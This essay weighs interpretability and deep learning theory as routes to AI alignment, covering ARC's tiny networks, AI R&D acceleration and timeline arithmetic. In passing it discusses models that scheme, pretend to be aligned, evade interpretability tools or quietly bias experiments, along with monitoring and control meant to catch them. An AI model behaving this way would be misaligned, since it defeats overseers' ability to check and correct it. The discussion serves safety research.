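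Newton and Darwin show that great discoveries can come without a plan, but we can't judge from them how often curiosity leads to discoveries, because we don't remember the curious people who found nothing. Their examples also don't help anyone choose between today's theories. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created the danger. Ngo's point about knowing in advance is harder to answer, because Anthropic conceded in 2023 that a capable but misaligned model might pass every test.

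In *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), David Bau, who leads an academic interpretability lab, also defended curiosity with the history of the telescope. By 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making spectacles, which were practical and very valuable. In 1609 Galileo ground lenses from Murano glass into a telescope and showed the Venetian senate that it could pick out distant ships. The senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing of practical interest, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity, because people now have a second example of intelligence and can take it apart to ask what thinking is.

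One reader objected that Galileo hadn't been idly curious, since he had long been working on the great questions of his day. Bau agreed and added that Copernicus had proposed sixty years earlier that the Earth orbits the Sun. With that correction, the story supports curiosity guided by a clear question, which is close to what Nanda's team recommends, though without the two-week limit. The story mostly doesn't address the safety argument, because Bau is defending science for its own sake and nobody in 1609 needed the answer by a deadline.

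### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the ambitious aim on safety grounds in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares studying a model's behaviour to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives a little information, and the programmer may still form a misleading picture. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Seeing a model's internal workings matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as they might if the model is scheming. Gao also expects very capable AI to look quite different from today's models. Researchers who know why an alignment method works have a better chance of foreseeing when it will stop working.

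Gao argues that ambitious interpretability work does get feedback. Researchers can remove everything from a network except the circuit that supposedly explains a behaviour, and check whether the behaviour remains. They can also write down what they think a feature means, replace its real activations with ones predicted from the description, and measure how much performance the model loses. All existing techniques score zero on the strictest tests, which Gao sees as room for progress, and he says there has already been some. In 2022, a well-known explanation of one simple language-model behaviour needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

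Gao acknowledges that his team got these results by training new models with very few connections, not by explaining ordinary ones. He guesses that the technique will extend to existing models, and hopes first for a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. He also lists SLT among the promising directions.

A commenter doubted that the goal makes sense, because a large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and answering even one question about it with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates the answer. The commenter asked why Gao wouldn't call the work pragmatic if good but uncertain answers were enough. Another commenter replied that ambitious work could still achieve more in the end. When developers use an interpretability tool to correct a model, they may train it to evade the tool, and a deeper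 understanding might be harder to evade.

### Tiny networks that nobody understands

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on theoretical approaches to alignment, has set a demanding test of the ambitious aim. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's standard is that an explanation should let someone estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from its parameters instead of running it on examples. In practice, ARC checks whether this estimate is at least as accurate as one from testing the network on random inputs with the same amount of computing. ARC's stricter standard for full understanding is that the facts the explanation has to check, plus whatever remains surprising, must total no more bits than the optimisation that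 went into the network.

The smallest network ARC discusses has 10 parameters. It receives two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and must find the second-largest, which is just the smaller one. It chooses x₁ when a score Δ is positive and x₀ when Δ is negative. ARC proved from the parameters that the possible inputs fall into six regions, and that in each region

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and vary between regions. In four regions, one only has to check which of the two is larger to show that the network is always right. In the other two, it is reliable only if a₀ and a₁ are nearly equal, and they match to about one part in 2¹¹. The network therefore fails only when x₀ and x₁ are almost the same, which happens about once in 2π × 2¹¹, or 13,000, cases. That is very close to the error rate ARC measured. The checks come to about 40 bits, which plausibly matches the optimisation, so ARC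 considers this network fully understood.

ARC can't simply repeat this for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. It used approximate symmetries to more or less understand a network with 32 parameters. The next network it studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 neurons, and finds the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. One of them tracks the largest number seen up to a step earlier, and ARC used the same idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the original network's other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC couldn't turn its partial understanding into a good estimate of that network's accuracy. Readers who took up the problem explained more of how the network works, but at first they couldn't produce a good estimate either.

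A pragmatist will say this result shows that if 432 parameters are too many, there is little hope for billions. ARC concludes from it that the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, and that understanding these probably needs to become easy before the field can understand large ones. The standard for full understanding is also much stricter than most safety work requires, and someone could fail to meet it while still knowing a lot about a network.

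The standard does have a practical purpose, though. Testers are unlikely to find a one-in-a-billion failure by trying a few million cases, but someone might be able to estimate its probability from the parameters. In May 2026, ARC reported progress on this, supported by both theory and experiment, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The method works on wide, untrained networks with random parameters, but the harder part is still to be done, because training creates most of the structure that alignment researchers want to explain.

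### Developments in 2026

Nanda's team has kept to its new course. Arthur Conmy, one of its members, published a 2026 paper on probes for use in production with Gemini. The team hasn't abandoned SAEs altogether, and in December 2025 it released a large set of them for Google's open Gemma 3 models. It has also published a series of short updates on Gemini's behaviour, and in one it questions the common assumption that models act better when they can tell they are being tested.

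The strongest recent challenge comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that the field, himself included, misread the early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in InceptionV1, a closely studied image model, were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames weak tools and ordinary flaws in the model's design. He finds that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret when the model has later design improvements but the same size and training data. His working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons in language models activate sparsely, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that researchers can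 predict when they will fire.

Nanda disputes Cammarata's claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). If Cammarata is right, one of the main obstacles Nanda's team named is much smaller than the team thought, and researchers may not need SAEs to untangle a network before they study it. They would still have to explain how the neurons work together. ARC's 432-parameter network has only 16 neurons, and describing several of them wasn't enough to explain why the network works.

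## Whether theory could still arrive before very capable AI

Someone can expect deep learning theory to succeed eventually and still doubt that it will be ready in time to help with alignment. Whether it will be ready depends on how long the theory takes to develop and how soon AI matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Nobody knows either, and both are changing because AI now speeds up research, including research on AI.

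### How long theory needs and how long there is

The optimists' own estimates are the best guide to how long theory will take. Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect learning mechanics to solve in the next decade. These include whether training favours simple functions in some precise sense, how to define the features a network learns, and how to predict the exponents of scaling laws. They add that major sciences have usually taken at least several decades to develop. They see this as a reason not to be too discouraged by the lack of a full theory so far, but it is less reassuring to people who think the theory is needed before very capable AI arrives.

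In 2023, Anthropic wrote that AI might equal or exceed people at most intellectual tasks within a decade. Its staff tended to think this picture of rapid progress was more likely right than wrong, but acknowledged that working on AI might have biased them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within 5 to 10 years. But he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he described the situation as a race. Deep learning theory was further from practical use than interpretability, so on his dates it was even less likely to be ready in time.

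In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues said they wanted their work to pay off within about ten years, with extra weight on the next two to five. They said they would want close feedback from experiments even if human-level AI were 20 years away, so their case for experiments doesn't depend on short timelines, though short timelines make it more urgent.

The best evidence on the current pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration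 over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) put this several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI takes over AI research very quickly.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up, because when researchers become more productive, their company has good reason to give them more computing power too. The time left for theory, however, depends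 more on the pace of progress than on its cause.

Even so, the pace surprised people who study it closely. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before he wrote, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Mowshowitz also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

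One participant in the forum discussion *Broad timelines* was less extreme, giving perhaps a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated in under two and a half years and a 50% chance in under five. On those odds, a theory that needs ten years of human work will probably arrive late.

A theorist could still reasonably bet on longer timelines, but should admit that the bet may do little good if timelines are short. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing each scenario by its probability and by how much difference one's work would make if it came true. The participant in *Broad timelines* thinks that work would also make more difference in short timelines, partly because they are riskier and partly because a world that has changed less is easier to plan for.

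### Whether AI could do the theory

People may not have to do ten years of work themselves. If AI comes to do most AI research, as in Todd's extrapolation, it could also work on theory. METR's evidence came largely from tasks with clear answers. Proving a conjecture that someone has already stated precisely is such a task, because a program such as Lean can check the proof.

But nobody has yet stated precisely what a theorem about why neural networks generalise should say, and this holds deep learning theory back more than a shortage of proofs does. Even if training favours simple functions, theorists still have to find out what "simple" means here. Simon and colleagues say it could refer to the length of the shortest program that computes the function, the size of the smallest circuit that does so, the size of the network's parameters, or something else.

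An AI system could pick one of these and prove deep theorems about it. Lean would confirm the proofs, but people might still not know whether the theorems applied to real networks. This has happened without AI. The VC bounds were correct, but they were useless for the large networks that engineers were building.

People can test definitions, though. Someone who proposes a measure of complexity can work out what a network should learn if the measure is right, then train one and check. Simon and colleagues emphasise that researchers can record every parameter and activation in a network, so feedback is quick, and AI could try many definitions this way. A definition meant to separate an aligned model from one that only pretends to be aligned would be much harder to test. Researchers would want confirmed examples of both, and the pretenders they have are mostly models they trained to pretend.

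Simon and colleagues also respond to the suggestion that people need not try to understand AI because it will understand itself first. They say that theory is already useful and will become more so. They think AI is unlikely to solve deep learning theory on its own, and expect the breakthroughs to come from human scientists working with AI. They add that anyone who cares about safety will want people to keep some oversight of AI, and that a theory people can follow would help with that.

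They wrote this in April 2026, and METR's findings seven months later make their second answer look weaker, at least for work with clear answers. The third answer has held up better. If an AI system produced both a theory of alignment and an argument that the theory shows the system to be safe, people would have good reason to check both.

Theory may also help without explaining all of deep learning. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of large language models to take considerable time, and hope that theories of smaller pieces will be useful in the meantime. One of their examples is a method that uses the neural tangent kernel to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. Alignment researchers want such methods, so a partial theory could help them even if a full one comes too late.

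### Leaving a theory for AI to finish

Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that partial progress on theory is valuable even for problems that would take people decades to solve. Once AI can do research, people will have to tell it what to work on, and they can direct it better if someone has already clarified the line of research. Otherwise, they will have to rely more on the AI's own judgement. Nesov was mainly thinking of agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed reasoners, but the argument also applies to learning mechanics and SLT, whose supporters have already written down many open problems.

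One commenter on Nesov's post argued that somebody has to decide to spend computing power on the research, and that if a company's leaders don't respect a theory, their AI systems probably won't work on it. Another replied that outsiders could use the publicly available models, and a third that companies might stop releasing their best ones. Some evidence on this now comes from Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz also quotes. He notes that AI companies have internal models more powerful than the public ones and can use them with something like 10,000 times more computing power.

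Another commenter agreed that half a theory is probably better than none, but guessed that short timelines reduce its value about tenfold because the same people could work on monitoring, interpretability or policy instead. The commenter also worried that an unfinished theory might point AI in the wrong direction, which is a serious worry given the record of the VC bounds.

The remaining difficulty is that the AI doing the research may be misaligned. Theory has an advantage over experiments here, because people can check a formal proof without trusting the AI that produced it. A misaligned AI could bias the many small choices in an experiment without anyone noticing. But people would still have to judge for themselves whether a proof's definitions and assumptions fit real networks.

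### When AI speeds up both sides

Suppose a useful theory needs ten years of work at human pace, very capable AI is four years away, and AI triples the speed of theoretical work after the first year. Theorists would then do 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 years' worth of work before very capable AI arrives, which is just enough.

But the same AI helps developers build more capable AI. If it doubles their speed after the first year, the remaining three years shrink to one and a half, and the deadline comes after two and a half years. Theorists, whose speed tripled after the first year, have then done only 1 + 3 × 1.5 = 5.5 years' worth of work.

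| Speed of theory after year one | Speed of AI development after year one | Deadline | Theory done, in years of human-pace work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 4 years | 4 |
| 3× | 1× | 4 years | 10 |
| 3× | 2× | 2.5 years | 5.5 |
| 3× | 3× | 2 years | 4 |
| 6× | 2× | 2.5 years | 10 |

If AI speeds up theory and AI development equally, theorists will get no further before very capable AI arrives than they would have without AI's help. In this example, AI has to speed up theory three times as much as it speeds up AI development for theory to arrive in time.

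There is some reason to think that theory could gain more. Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If AI multiplies research labour by 3.5 and computing power stays the same, developers' progress only doubles, because researchers have more ideas than they can test. Mathematicians need few experiments, so the extra labour might help them more. But even if theory sped up by the full factor of 3.5, its gain would be only 1.75 times the developers' gain, well short of three times.

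Theorists may not get an equal share of AI labour either, since companies have commercial reasons to use AI to improve their products. A successful theory would also help developers. Simon and colleagues hope it will bring better performance from the same computing power and data, which would make very capable AI arrive sooner.

### The deadline for experimental work

Experimenters face the same deadline as theorists. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal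 version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions. If they are right, the main reason the risk is low will weaken as models become more capable, however many experiments people have done by then.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came to a similar conclusion about AI that does AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure.

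Experimenters have an advantage over theorists because they can use unfinished work. A monitor that catches half of a model's attempts at sabotage is useful, while an incomplete proof that the model is safe may not be. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research planned on that basis in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025). He imagined a company that expected to build human-level AI by 2027 and would accept a delay of at most three months. He assumed no major breakthroughs in alignment and asked what people should do with slightly better versions of existing tools.

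At a minimum, he wanted the company to prevent theft of its models and to make sure the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research wasn't successfully scheming. He proposed keeping models' written reasoning readable and monitoring it closely. If that became impossible, he would rely on control, meaning precautions that should work even if the model is scheming. A trustworthy system could then do a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year.

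Hobbhahn said that his plan had almost no theoretical grounding and was nowhere near sufficient. The plan still requires deeper research, but leaves much of it to AI. In effect, experimenters would have to make AI trustworthy enough to do the work that theorists couldn't finish. This is more modest than proving that every future system is safe, but they would have to do it without the theory.

### Buying time

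People can also try to delay very capable AI to give theory more time. In a reply to Hobbhahn, one commenter pointed out that his plan assumes governments don't get involved and relies mostly on technical tools. The commenter sketched an alternative in which the US government oversees AI development much more closely, improves security and curbs the race between companies. By November 2026, AP (2026) was reporting METR's findings alongside calls for a slowdown.

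Amodei had proposed a narrower way to gain time. He thought that well-enforced controls on chip exports to China could give the United States and other democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend making interpretability more reliable before building the most powerful systems. Without a lead, he expected competition to make any slowdown essentially impossible. Tadepalli's analysis suggests that governments could also slow AI development by limiting how much computing power companies use for research, if computing power explains much of the recent acceleration.

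In the invented example, theorists were four and a half years' worth of work short when the deadline came after two and a half years. At three times human pace, they would need another year and a half to finish. Hobbhahn's three months would give them only nine months' worth of work, but a two-year delay would be more than enough. This assumes they can keep using existing AI systems while developers hold off building stronger ones. If theorists also lost access to those systems during a pause, they would return to human pace and need the full four and a half years.
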